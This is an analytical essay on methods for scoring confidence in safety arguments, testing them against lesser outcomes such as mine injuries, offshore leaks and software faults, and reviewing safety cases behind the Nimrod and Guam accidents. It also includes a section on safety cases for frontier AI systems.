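The variant of Duan and colleagues' example concerns an airport X-ray machine that must not overexpose passengers. A formal proof gives 95% belief that the software is correct, and a failed test gives 95% disbelief. The formula combines these into 49% belief and 49% disbelief. Adding a fairly weak inspection of the source code then raises belief above disbelief. But the proof and the inspection could both miss a wrongly set compiler option, which a test would catch. Normal practice is to find out why a test failed, but someone who sees a score of 0.90 for the whole system may not bother.

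Counting resolved defeaters, as Goodenough and colleagues propose, has a similar weakness. If a team resolves nine trivial doubts and leaves one fatal doubt open, the count is nine out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that such a count is not a probability and that nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved doubt adds.

Graydon and Holloway list Cyra and Górski's technique among those that mask missing evidence, but a variant in their appendix shows that the technique can also report too little confidence when the evidence is good. In that variant, the analyst is sure that the engineers have controlled four of 20 hazards, has very high confidence about 13 and has high confidence about the other three. The technique multiplies these beliefs and reports "very low confidence" in the system. Multiplying 20 beliefs of 0.95 would likewise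 give about 0.36. A threshold strict enough to reject a system with one neglected hazard would also reject a large system with good but imperfect evidence throughout.

### Dividing up the hazards

The number of hazards in a system depends partly on how the analyst lists them. An analyst can list "overdose" once or list each way it could happen as a separate hazard. This choice should hardly affect the score if the precautions and evidence stay the same, but Yamamoto's technique is sensitive to it. Graydon and Holloway took the argument with ten hazards, one of them probably not under control, and merged the other nine into one. The score fell from 1.85, which rounds to "strongly satisfied", to 1.25, which rounds to "satisfied".

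Their most dramatic example of this fault depends on an arithmetic error. They merge 19 of the 21 hazards in the variant of Ayoub and colleagues' argument and report that its sufficiency drops from 0.765 to 0.079, which makes an acceptable argument unacceptable. But 0.079 is the sum of the hazards' shares divided by 21, and the merged argument has only three hazards. Dividing by three gives a sufficiency of 0.555 and an uncertainty of 0.075, whereas they report an uncertainty of 0.868. Ayoub and colleagues reject an argument when its uncertainty is very high relative to its sufficiency, so the merged argument would probably still pass. The score still changes by 0.21 for no good reason, which is a milder version of the same fault.

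Splitting a hazard can change the average because all hazards have equal weight. If each hazard's weight were its share of the total risk, an analyst who split a hazard would also split its weight, and the average would not change. None of the papers explains how to find such weights. Weighting by risk would not prevent masking either, because a system could neglect a hazard that carries 2% of the risk and still score 0.98.

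Three techniques each failed in a different way. The SERENE project's method rates how often failures occur separately from how severe they are, so it cannot distinguish a system whose worst failures are its rarest from one whose worst failures are its most common. Graydon and Holloway give two examples that get identical scores, although the expected harm from one is about a million times that from the other. The technique of Nair and colleagues includes the question of whether there is "information on the competency of the personnel". A record proving that two engineers are incompetent would justify the answer "absolutely" and give their work a very high rating. In the technique of Zhao and colleagues, confidence that the list of hazards is complete can fall from 99.9% to 0.1% while confidence in the system's safety falls only from 90% to 86%.

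Defenders can reply that any method fails in unusual cases and may still do better on average than an unaided expert, though none of the papers reports a study showing that one does. They also can't easily call the inputs unfair, since most came from their own examples.

### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give the most detailed answer in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Assurance 2.0 is their approach to writing and assessing safety cases. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that each claim follows from the claims beneath it, and search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. They calculate a score only after resolving every serious doubt. The score is a subjective probability that the top claim is true. Each step in the argument has a "sideclaim" that states the conditions under which its reasoning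 works, for example that the list of hazards is complete. Reviewers multiply their confidence in the combined subclaims by their confidence in the sideclaim to get their confidence in the claim above.

Their central idea is that the right way to combine subclaims depends on how the subclaims relate to each other. When an analyst does not know how two claims depend on each other, the Fréchet bounds give the limits within which the answer must lie. If claims A and B have probabilities a and b,

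max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

Two lines of evidence that each cover 49% of the possible reasons for doubting a claim together cover 74% if they are independent, 49% if they overlap completely, and 98% if they do not overlap at all. The paper's rules for three subclaims give very different results when the confidences are c₁ = 0.90, c₂ = 0.85 and c₃ = 0.80.

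| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | max(0, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 2) | 0.55 |
| All must hold, independent | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | c₁ × P(c₂ given c₁) × P(c₃ given both) | 0.761 |
| Separate parts of the problem, equal weights | Average | 0.85 |
| Separate parts, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.865 |
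| Same ground, one line of evidence covering the rest | Largest of the three | 0.90 |
| Same ground, independent lines of evidence | 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃) | 0.997 |

The third row assumes conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95. The same three ratings can produce anything from 0.55 to 0.997, so the analyst's decision about how the subclaims relate can matter more than the ratings.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect their method. They are right about the incomplete hazard list, because near-total distrust of the list brings the score close to zero. They accept the criticism of multiplication. Their earlier method multiplied confidences or added up doubts, and they now recommend this only in special cases, such as a chain of steps that each depend on the last. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied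 Assurance 2.0 to AI systems, notes that they had recommended using the earlier method's values only for comparison.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their averages can also mask one weak subclaim among many. They reply that reviewers would never have judged such a subclaim true, so the argument would have failed before anyone calculated a score. This defence works for a hazard with no evidence at all, but only because the reviewers catch the flaw, and the formula itself is no better than Yamamoto's. The average can still hide a subclaim that reviewers accept with some hesitation. For example, twenty subclaims at 0.95 and one at 0.70 average 0.94. Bloomfield and Rushby say that looking at the individual numbers will expose the weak one, which is a good reason to collect those numbers but doesn't support averaging them.

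They call the objection about dividing up hazards contrived. If an analyst splits one subclaim at 0.95 into ten, each still at 0.95, and leaves another at 0.50, the plain average rises from 0.725 to 0.909. They answer that arguments usually divide naturally, and that ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. The point about test campaigns is true, but in Graydon and Holloway's examples the evidence for each hazard is as strong after the split as before, and weighting by risk is the better answer.

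The new rules can fail the same kind of test. In one of the paper's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.995. The authors multiply this by 0.90, their confidence that the methods are independent, and get 89.5%. The second favourable result has therefore lowered confidence below the 95% justified by testing alone. The Fréchet bound for "A or B" rules this out, however much the methods overlap. Even if the methods are not independent, the test results still count, so the answer should be at least 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 0.99.

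The weighted average for separate hazards has a deeper problem. A safety case normally claims that a system will cope with every kind of situation it meets, but the average estimates the probability that it will cope with just one. In the paper's example, hazard 1 alone accounts for 60% of the risk, hazard 2 alone for 30%, and all other situations for 10%, with confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80. The average, 0.905, is a sound estimate for one situation drawn at random according to those weights. Over years of use, however, a pump may meet all three, and the probability that it copes with every one can't exceed the lowest confidence, 0.80, by the Fréchet bound for "A and B".

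For steps whose subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend drawing a Bayesian network by hand. In their example, they use one to judge how strongly passing its tests shows that software is correct. With their starting numbers, incorrect software would pass 33% of the time. If the developers must first show that the specification is testable, the figure falls to 13%. They admit that the inputs were "plucked from the air" and value the exercise because it shows which part of the evidence is weakest. The network can serve this purpose even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as it identifies the right weakness.

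### Newer rules and the cost of using them

Two papers from 2026 refine the calculations further. According to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, notations such as GSN show how an argument fits together but do not define how to compute confidence from it. The paper supplies rules in subjective logic, which records an opinion as shares of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and applies them to a whole argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* uses the same logic to revise scores while a system is running. A precise definition makes a method easier to test, since two analysts can no longer read the formulas differently. But the first paper, like most of those that Graydon and Holloway reviewed, illustrates its rules with a single simple example.

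Graydon and Holloway had also complained that nobody knew whether the techniques were practicable for a full-sized argument. One technique requires at least 51 diagram elements for each piece of evidence. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated the work for three methods: Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian networks, a Dempster–Shafer method, and Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed themselves. Certus replaces numbers with nine levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain", and lets the analyst write the rule for each step. For an argument with C claims and E pieces of evidence, the number of decisions is

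p × C + v × E

where p is the number of settings for each claim and v the number of ratings for each piece of evidence. They took the size of a typical argument from six published cases, which gave about 226 claims and 132 pieces of evidence.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
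| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

In the average case, software defaults handle four steps in five. No analyst was timed, and the hours are estimates based on five minutes for each decision about a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step, so evidence accounts for 11 of Certus's 13 hours. The Dempster–Shafer method takes about twice as long, mainly because it requires two ratings of each piece of evidence and the model allows as much time for the second as for the first. An analyst who has just read a test report could probably give both at once. If so, the three methods take about the same time, and even 26 hours is little compared with the work of writing a large safety case. Time would then be a weak reason for rejecting calculated scores, and their accuracy would matter more.

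### Where obvious verdicts run out

A counterexample shows that a method can't be trusted on every argument, and what kind of argument to be careful with, but the method may still beat unaided experts on average. For many of the techniques it is also hard to say what has failed, because few of the papers state what score is high enough for a system to enter service. Yamamoto, for example, never said that a score of 1.85 out of 2 meant approval, though it looks as if it does.

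Passing such tests proves even less. Suppose a rule gives an argument the score of its weakest subclaim. One neglected hazard brings the score to zero, and splitting a hazard into ten equally well-supported parts leaves it unchanged, so the rule avoids both of the main objections. A rule that squares the weakest score avoids them too. The two rules rank all arguments in the same order and agree about the hopeless and the perfect ones, but an argument that scores 0.90 under the first scores 0.81 under the second. If these are probabilities that a system is safe, the second rule implies nearly twice as many unsafe systems as the first, and finding out which is closer to the truth would take outcomes of some kind, because testing the rules on arguments with obvious verdicts can't settle it.

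Even the obvious verdicts are expert judgements. Graydon and Holloway call a result "not plausible" and expect other engineers to agree, and nearly all of them would if the system had a known uncontrolled hazard. But they are judging how well the argument justifies its claim, and a system with a bad argument may never hurt anyone. Engineers are less likely to agree in less extreme cases, as the dispute over dividing up hazards shows. Developers usually repair glaring gaps before they submit a safety case, so the arguments that regulators find hard to judge are mostly less extreme. A regulator might have to compare an argument that has moderate evidence for every hazard with one that has strong evidence for most hazards and thin evidence for two.

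## Incidents, leftover faults and other lesser outcomes

Smaller failures are much more common than catastrophes. Offshore platforms leak gas dozens of times a year, mines report far more injuries than deaths, and analysts who search certified software usually find faults in it. A researcher could grade a set of safety arguments, then count the smaller failures in each system to see whether those with weak arguments had more. If those systems failed twice as often as the others, about 60 failures would be enough to show it. At recent rates, British offshore installations have that many serious leaks in under three years.

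Judging methods by smaller failures works only if those failures share enough causes with catastrophes that a method which predicts one also predicts the other. Suppose one reviewing method is good at spotting poorly tested software and another at spotting hazards that nobody listed. A hospital pump with poorly tested software might freeze every few weeks, and each freeze would go into the record. A pump with no provision for a flat battery might run for years without trouble and then kill a patient. The first method would score better on a count of smaller failures, even if the second saved more lives.

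### The accident triangle

The belief that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied about 50,000 workplace incidents and published his findings in the 1930s. He reported 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents with no injury for every major injury. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle, and many took it to mean that preventing the small events would also prevent the large ones.

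*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reviews the dispute over Heinrich's ratio of minor to severe accidents. Nobody can check the ratio because his data no longer exist, and a study in healthcare found no fixed ratio. Fred Manuele argued that fatal accidents often happen without any warning from lesser ones. Some studies have found that minor and severe accidents have the same causes, while others have found that their causes differ.

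Yorio and Moore tested whether lesser events at a workplace predict a death there, using government records for 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They counted each mine's injuries and near misses in one year and checked whether anyone died there in the next. At least one miner died in 668 of the mine-years, roughly one in 300. The table gives odds ratios, the factor by which each event multiplies the odds of a death in the following year.

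| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio, taken alone | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| One more permanently disabling injury | 6.6 | 1.37 |
| One more injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | No clear effect |
| One more injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | No clear effect |
| One more reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 1 to 16 lost or restricted days in all, against none | 2.55 | No clear effect |
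| 17 to 100 days, against none | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| More than 100 days, against none | 17.34 | 2.69 |

In the first four rows, the last column also adjusts for the other kinds of event. Most of the effect disappears once the analysis adjusts for hours worked, because larger mines have more events of every kind, including deaths. Even so, a mine with more than 100 lost days had well over twice the odds of a death that its size would suggest, although Yorio and Moore chose the boundaries between the groups after trying several, which may exaggerate the result. These events are also a weak guide to whether any one mine will have a death, since even in the worst group more than nine mines in ten would have none the following year.

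The study supports a modest version of the triangle, but it does not test whether small and large accidents share causes. A badly run mine may have many falls and also poor control of explosive gas, and the falls would then predict an explosion despite having no other connection to it. That is good enough for deciding which mines to inspect, but it helps less with judging safety arguments, because a mine where people often fall might still have an excellent argument about gas. Nearly all the fatal years involved a single death, so the study also provides little evidence about disasters.

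Injury rates can diverge widely from process safety, which is the control of flammable and toxic materials. On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180, according to the Energy Institute's *Occupational safety vs process safety* (2011). An independent inquiry, the Baker Panel, found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety. *How Do You Measure Process Safety Performance?* (2014), a bulletin from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, quotes the panel's finding that this "significantly hindered" BP's "perception of process risk".

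Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Most injuries come from everyday hazards such as trips and falls, so an injury rate mainly measures how well a company controls those hazards. He had earlier studied the gas plant at Longford in Australia, which suffered a major explosion. According to the summary of his account in Psych Safety's *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators*, the plant had an impeccable record on lost-time injuries but managed its major hazards quite poorly. The Energy Institute accordingly draws separate triangles for personal and process safety, with only a slight correlation between them, though the drawing illustrates that correlation and does not measure it.

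CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* explains that the chemical industry began counting escapes of material and energy after Texas City, partly because the inquiries had called for better measures. The best candidates for a substitute criterion are lesser events that must happen before a catastrophe can, such as a leak of flammable gas before an explosion, rather than injuries like a twisted ankle that don't lead to one.

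### Leaks, precursors and recalls

Britain has counted such events offshore for decades. Companies there must submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and report certain leaks of oil and gas. Under HSE's classification, a leak is minor, significant or major depending on its potential to cause a major accident if it ignited, as the industry body OEUK explains in *Hydrocarbon Releases Statistics*.

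The number of major and significant leaks has fallen a long way. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* gives 113 for 2001/02, the baseline for HSE's target of 60 by 2007/08. There were 61 in 2008/09, then 85 and 73 in the next two years, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks*. In 2025 there were 19, none of them major, down from 27 the year before. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in ten. The longer decline is too large to be due to chance, but the industry has also shrunk, and having fewer installations reduces the number of leaks.

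The total for all leaks is harder to interpret, since it includes minor leaks that companies reported only because European rules required it. There were 30 of these in 2024 and 11 in 2025. The total fell by 27%, from 92 to 67, according to HSE's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), but without these leaks it fell from 62 to 56, and the number of minor leaks rose slightly, from 35 to 37.

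In *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2*, HSE had already suspected that an earlier surge in minor leaks reflected better reporting. Severity is also partly a matter of judgement. HSE agreed the severity definitions with the industry it regulates (*Quarterly HCR 2026 Q1*, 2026). Some significant gas releases in 2024 were moved to a lower class because of where they happened or how far they could have escalated, according to minutes of a May 2025 meeting (HSE, 2025). Each change may have been justified, but if the people who reclassify a leak also know how well they rated the installation's safety case, that rating could influence the new class and contaminate the criterion.

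HSE's counts are national totals by severity, so they don't show how strong anyone judged a particular installation's safety argument to be. A researcher could test whether installations with stronger arguments leak less by giving assessors old safety cases without the leak histories, then comparing their grades with each installation's later leaks per year of operation. HSE has described some installations as much poorer performers than others, so there are differences to explain. The researcher would need to adjust for age and size, as Yorio and Moore did for hours worked, because an old platform with many joints tends to leak more than a new one, however strong its safety case.

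In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses a risk model to estimate the probability that a reported event, such as the failure of a backup pump, would have led to core damage. It calls the event a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Adding the probabilities gives an expected number of accidents even when there have been none. For example, ten events at one in 10,000 each add up to 0.001 expected accidents. If they happened over 1,000 reactor-years, the expected rate is one accident per million reactor-years.

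This gets more information out of each event than a simple count does, but the information comes partly from the model. If the analysts, like the original risk assessment, have overlooked a route to core damage, they will give an event on that route a low probability. Precursors can therefore show that equipment fails more often than an assessment assumed, but they are poor at exposing what the assessment left out. The programme doesn't compare methods of judging safety arguments either, because it scores events rather than the quality of the argument for the plant where they happened.

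Medical devices offer a third kind of record. The US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers of infusion pumps to submit an assurance case when they seek clearance, and pump recalls are frequent enough to count. But a recall notice describes the fault, not how convincing reviewers found the argument, and reviewers accepted the argument for every pump cleared with one. Comparing pumps cleared with and without assurance cases would not solve this, because those with assurance cases are newer and also differ in design and in the rules under which they were made. Recalls also depend on how hard a manufacturer looks for faults. A manufacturer that investigates every complaint may recall more pumps than a careless one, so treating recalls as failures could make the careful company look worse.

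### Faults left in certified software

For software, one criterion is the number of faults that remain after development, which analysts can count using static analysis without waiting for anything to go wrong in service. Andy German's *Software Static Code Analysis* (2003), published in the defence software magazine CrossTalk, reports what analysts found in British military aircraft programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines. They counted anomalies, a broad term for anything wrong.

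| Programming language | Anomalies per 1,000 lines, average | Worst program |
|---|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 | 500 |
| Pascal | 50 | 167 |
| Ada | 25 | 50 |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada | 4 | Not given |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share held for every language, a 100,000-line program would contain about 25 such faults if written in average Ada, or four if written in SPARK, which would be enough to compare programs.

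German also compared levels of assurance. DO-178B, the forerunner of DO-178C, sets its strictest objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. Level B's objectives are slightly less strict and require less testing. If the extra work removes faults, Level A code should have fewer, but German found no significant difference between the levels. This comes close to testing a judging method, since the level is in effect a rating of how much assurance the software has had.

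Daniels (2019) disputes that reading in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. He led one of the teams that analysed the code for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. He says that most of it had not yet undergone the verification that DO-178B requires, because the analysts worked while the developers were still writing. Code analysed before that process is complete can't show what the process achieves. The analysts also recorded anomalies ranging from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. The worst program, with 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines, came from a supplier that had never written safety-critical software before, and a certification representative rejected it.

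Daniels was recalling work from about 1996, and in 2014 he had cited German's finding on Levels A and B without objecting to it. German calls the analysis retrospective. An abstract by Granville and Harrison (1998) shows that the assessment began before the Ministry of Defence took delivery of the aircraft, which fits Daniels's account but doesn't establish how much of the code had finished verification. Because Daniels was there and gives specific reasons, the comparison of levels is best disregarded unless someone can show which programs were complete.

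He does accept the ranking of languages, but the SPARK figure comes from a single program. In the same discussion, another engineer, Mike Ellims, asked whether the language or the programmers were better. Hills (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, adds that colleges teach Ada as part of engineering reliable systems but teach C as plain programming. Studies of safety arguments would face the same doubt as studies of standards, since careful developers may produce both good arguments and good software.

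*Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) shows how much the count depends on the person counting. A tool produced 2,462 findings in about 166,000 lines of code from a mature and widely used industrial control system, or 14.85 per 1,000 lines. Analysts judged 95 of them significant, merged these into 13 issues, and ended with eight, or 0.07 per 1,000 lines in the 120,000 lines they counted at that stage. The two rates differ more than 200-fold. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, whom Stroud quotes, wrote in 2006 that about one fault per 1,000 lines was considered world class. German's anomalies and Stroud's significant findings are different things, so a comparison of the two figures would reflect the counting rules more than the software.

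One of Stroud's eight faults concerns a clock that the program reads in two steps. If the clock ticks over between the steps, the reading is wrong. The program reads the clock once a second, and each reading has about a 1.5 in a billion chance of being wrong, so a single device would get a wrong reading about once in 20.8 years. Sixty devices would produce one about every four months. Testing is unlikely to reveal such a fault, which makes retrospective inspection a better source of data than service records. But at least half of the eight faults affected diagnostic functions, so counting significant faults does not show how many were dangerous.

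Counting coding faults also misses mistakes in the specification. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, notes that in most computer-related airliner incidents the program did exactly what its specification required. When a Lufthansa Airbus overran the runway at Warsaw, for example, the software behaved as specified, but that behaviour was unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

Daniels also points out that nobody has published the defect rate that Level A software achieves. He proposes an experiment in which two teams verify existing open-source software to DO-178B. One team would work to Level D. The other would work to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B and then Level A. Researchers could then measure how many defects each level finds for the effort. Because the experiment would not depend on company records, it would avoid a problem that Graydon and Holloway identify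 in historical data, where one company may log every defect while another logs only those it finds after its first round of tests.

The experiment would show what the work at each level uncovers, and it could be repeated with safety arguments. Teams could write a full safety case for each program, assessors could grade the cases, and analysts who had not seen the grades could count the remaining faults. Nothing published on the C-130J makes this comparison. Daniels spent six months writing part of the aircraft's safety case, but neither he nor German compares the fault counts with a grade for any of its arguments.

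### Frontier AI

A new frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose models, can reach a very large number of users soon after its developer has assessed its risks, so evidence of smaller failures can arrive in months. That may make these systems better suited to this kind of test than aircraft or reactors, but an incident counts against an assessment only if it contradicts a claim in the assessment.

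*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The template's main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A single small intrusion would not refute this, since a reader may still think the risk acceptable. But one clear counterexample would refute either of the two stronger claims beneath it, which are that the system would not make attackers more capable of conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

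A developer may prefer a more modest claim, for example that the probability of harm above a stated sum is at most a stated percentage. According to the paper, such a claim is easier to be confident in but harder for any incident to contradict. Scoring developers by how often incidents contradicted their claims would therefore reward cautious wording as well as accurate judgement.

The same paper compares confidence in a safety case with confidence in a weather forecast. If it has rained on one in 20 of the days that a forecaster said would be sunny, the forecaster can fairly claim 95% confidence in the next such forecast. Safety assessments of AI would need a similar record of claims and outcomes, though a fairly short one could expose serious overconfidence. If developers made 20 separate claims with a justified 95% confidence in each, about one claim would fail, and the chance of four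 or more failing would be less than 2%.

Checking the confidence that a whole argument needs is much harder. According to the paper, a fragment of the cyber case with seven independent parts needs 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. By the rule of three, supporting a figure that high directly would take more than 400 similar claims without a failure. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in parts that concern uncertain future events.

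Risk ratings expressed in words make the checking even harder. If a developer rates a risk "very low", an incident follows, and the next assessment rates the risk "low", readers can't tell whether the first rating was wrong or the model had changed. They could tell more if the developer had said in advance which events it expected not to see, and over what period.

The more basic difficulty is that the model keeps changing. Developers often replace models and alter their safeguards, so an incident may involve a version that the assessment did not cover. Repairs after an incident change the system again. Aircraft change too, but a fleet flies for decades, which is long enough to collect data on one design.

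Developers also decide much of what the public learns about failures. A company that monitors its models closely and reports what it finds will have a longer list of incidents than one that does neither, so a researcher who counted published incidents would rank the careful company lower. Offshore operators have a similar incentive to stay silent, but British law requires them to report certain leaks, and HSE publishes definitions of severity. Comparing AI developers would require at least a common rule on what counts as an incident and an outside body that can check whether developers follow it.

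Finally, an incident is most informative when it can be traced to a step in an argument. The paper had to work from a template, and it reports no known standard guidelines for how frontier developers should assess confidence. There is also no equivalent of DO-178C that sets how much assurance a given level of risk requires, so developers decide for themselves. Most published risk assessments of AI models list tests and conclusions without explaining the reasoning that connects them. When such an assessment turns out to be wrong, it is hard to tell whether a test gave a false result, a hazard was missing from the list, or the conclusion never followed from the evidence.

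## Reviews of safety cases that preceded accidents

After a serious accident, investigators can often tell which part of a safety argument failed. They have the document that the regulator or customer accepted and usually know how the accident happened, so they can look for the claim that should have ruled it out. A researcher can then ask what a good judging method would have revealed in the document beforehand. This substitute for counting accidents can start with just one, and it deals with catastrophes rather than lesser events such as leaks or coding faults.

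### Working back from the accident

In *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle*, Greenwell, Strunk and Knight (2004) argued that investigators often learn less than they could about flaws in the safety argument. They proposed a framework for learning more about these flaws and illustrated it with the failures of a safety system used in air traffic control.

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, a later paper by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, explains the logic behind such reviews. A failure comes from an event that the analysts either did not foresee or foresaw but thought very improbable. An unforeseen event means that the safety case must have had a defect, because its estimate of the total risk covered only foreseen events. If the analysts did foresee the event, the accident may reflect a bad estimate or bad luck.

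Finding a defect in this sense is easy because every safety case leaves something out. The original reviewer can hardly be blamed for missing what nobody could have known, so a review after an accident has to establish both what was wrong with the argument and what information was available when someone accepted it.

A review also has to establish what sort of failure occurred, because only false premises and bad inferences test a method for judging arguments. The hospital pump's argument has a false premise if the bench test used the wrong model of air detector, and a bad inference if it overlooks the battery. But if the argument is sound and a patient dies because the hospital stopped replacing the battery every year, as the argument requires, the death is weak evidence of how well the argument was judged.

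Whether poor operation counts as a flaw in a safety argument depends on how much the argument covers operation. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, divides the top claim into two parts: that the aircraft is safe to operate, and that its operators are operating it safely. Evidence for the second part includes training records and checks on crews. If an argument includes that second part, poor operation makes a premise false, and an assessor who accepted weak evidence for the premise made a mistake.

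### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked or overflowed into a compartment in the lower fuselage and ignited on a hot-air pipe. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no automatic fire suppression.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary is reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005,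 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The finished safety case presented the aircraft as safe, and the project team had rated the risk of this fire, Hazard H73, as "Tolerable". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The project team then classified the outstanding hazards itself. QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of the company's reports.

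The rating of H73 was a false premise. According to Army Technology, Air Commodore George Baber, who headed the project team, told the inquest that his team had made mistakes in the hazard assessment. They had graded the explosion as improbable, but he now called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. An inspection of the compartment's layout could have revealed this flaw before the accident.

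Those involved in the safety case also widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the document as paperwork. This was a bad inference because 30 years of flying is too little to rule out a substantial risk of fire. A fleet of 20 aircraft would accumulate 600 aircraft-years in that time. By the rule of three, even a record with no fires would exclude only rates above 1 in 200 per aircraft-year. At that rate, the fleet would have a fire every ten years on average.

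The aircraft also changed over the period the record covered. The manufacturers fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969, added another in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, adds that the RAF used the fleet more heavily from the late 1990s and kept extending its service life. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. This warning came four months before the project team finished the safety case.

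A structural check of BAE's reports would have shown the problem at once, because 40% of the hazards were still open. A count of resolved doubts would have shown it too, since no more than 60% could have been resolved. The project team's version is a harder test of these methods. Once the team had classified the open hazards, the structure looked complete, and any score built from the team's ratings would have been high. Only a reviewer who compared the rating of H73 with the aircraft, or with the records behind the rating, would have had reason to object.

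Tim Kelly, who devised the staged review, had described this trap. A diagram may contain the claim that the engineers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, but refer the reader to a hazard log that shows a much less tidy situation. Haddon-Cave quotes this example in his speech and warns engineers against taking comfort from a complicated diagram.

The Nimrod safety case is a poor test of expert review, however, because hardly anyone reviewed it. The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully and QinetiQ's representatives did not read them at all. A method that works well when reviewers use it could have failed in the same way. The example is better evidence that a regulator should check whether reviewers have read the document.

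The speech also lists twelve shortcomings that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases generally. Three are faults of reasoning that a reviewer might detect by reading the safety case: giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, describing an old aircraft as designed, ignoring its age, and arguing that a system is safe without asking what might make it unsafe. Most of the others concern how organisations buy, write and use safety cases. Someone could turn the reasoning faults into a checklist, but would still have to show that it separates dangerous systems from safe ones.

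### The warning system at Guam

On 6 August 1997 Korean Air flight 801 descended too early on its approach to Guam and hit a hill 3.3 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Investigators attributed the crash largely to pilot error. They also found that the airport's minimum safe altitude warning system, software that uses radar data to send controllers an alert when an aircraft is too low, would not have issued one.

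Greenwell and Knight, in *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?*, analyse the safety argument implicit in the system's design, which puts four barriers between an aircraft and the ground: a radio signal that marks the correct descent path, the crew's own monitoring, an alarm in the cockpit, and the controllers' warning system. An accident requires all of them to fail. If each barrier fails once in 100 approaches, independently of the others, all four fail together once in 100 million approaches.

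At Guam, two of the barriers were already missing. The descent signal was out of service, which the crew knew, and managers had switched off nearly all of the controllers' warning system. Without those two, the same arithmetic gives one joint failure in 10,000 approaches. Nuisance alarms may also have weakened two barriers at once, which would mean the barriers were not independent. Managers had switched off the controllers' system because it gave needless alarms, and the crew largely ignored the cockpit callouts, possibly because such alarms were also known to go off needlessly over Guam.

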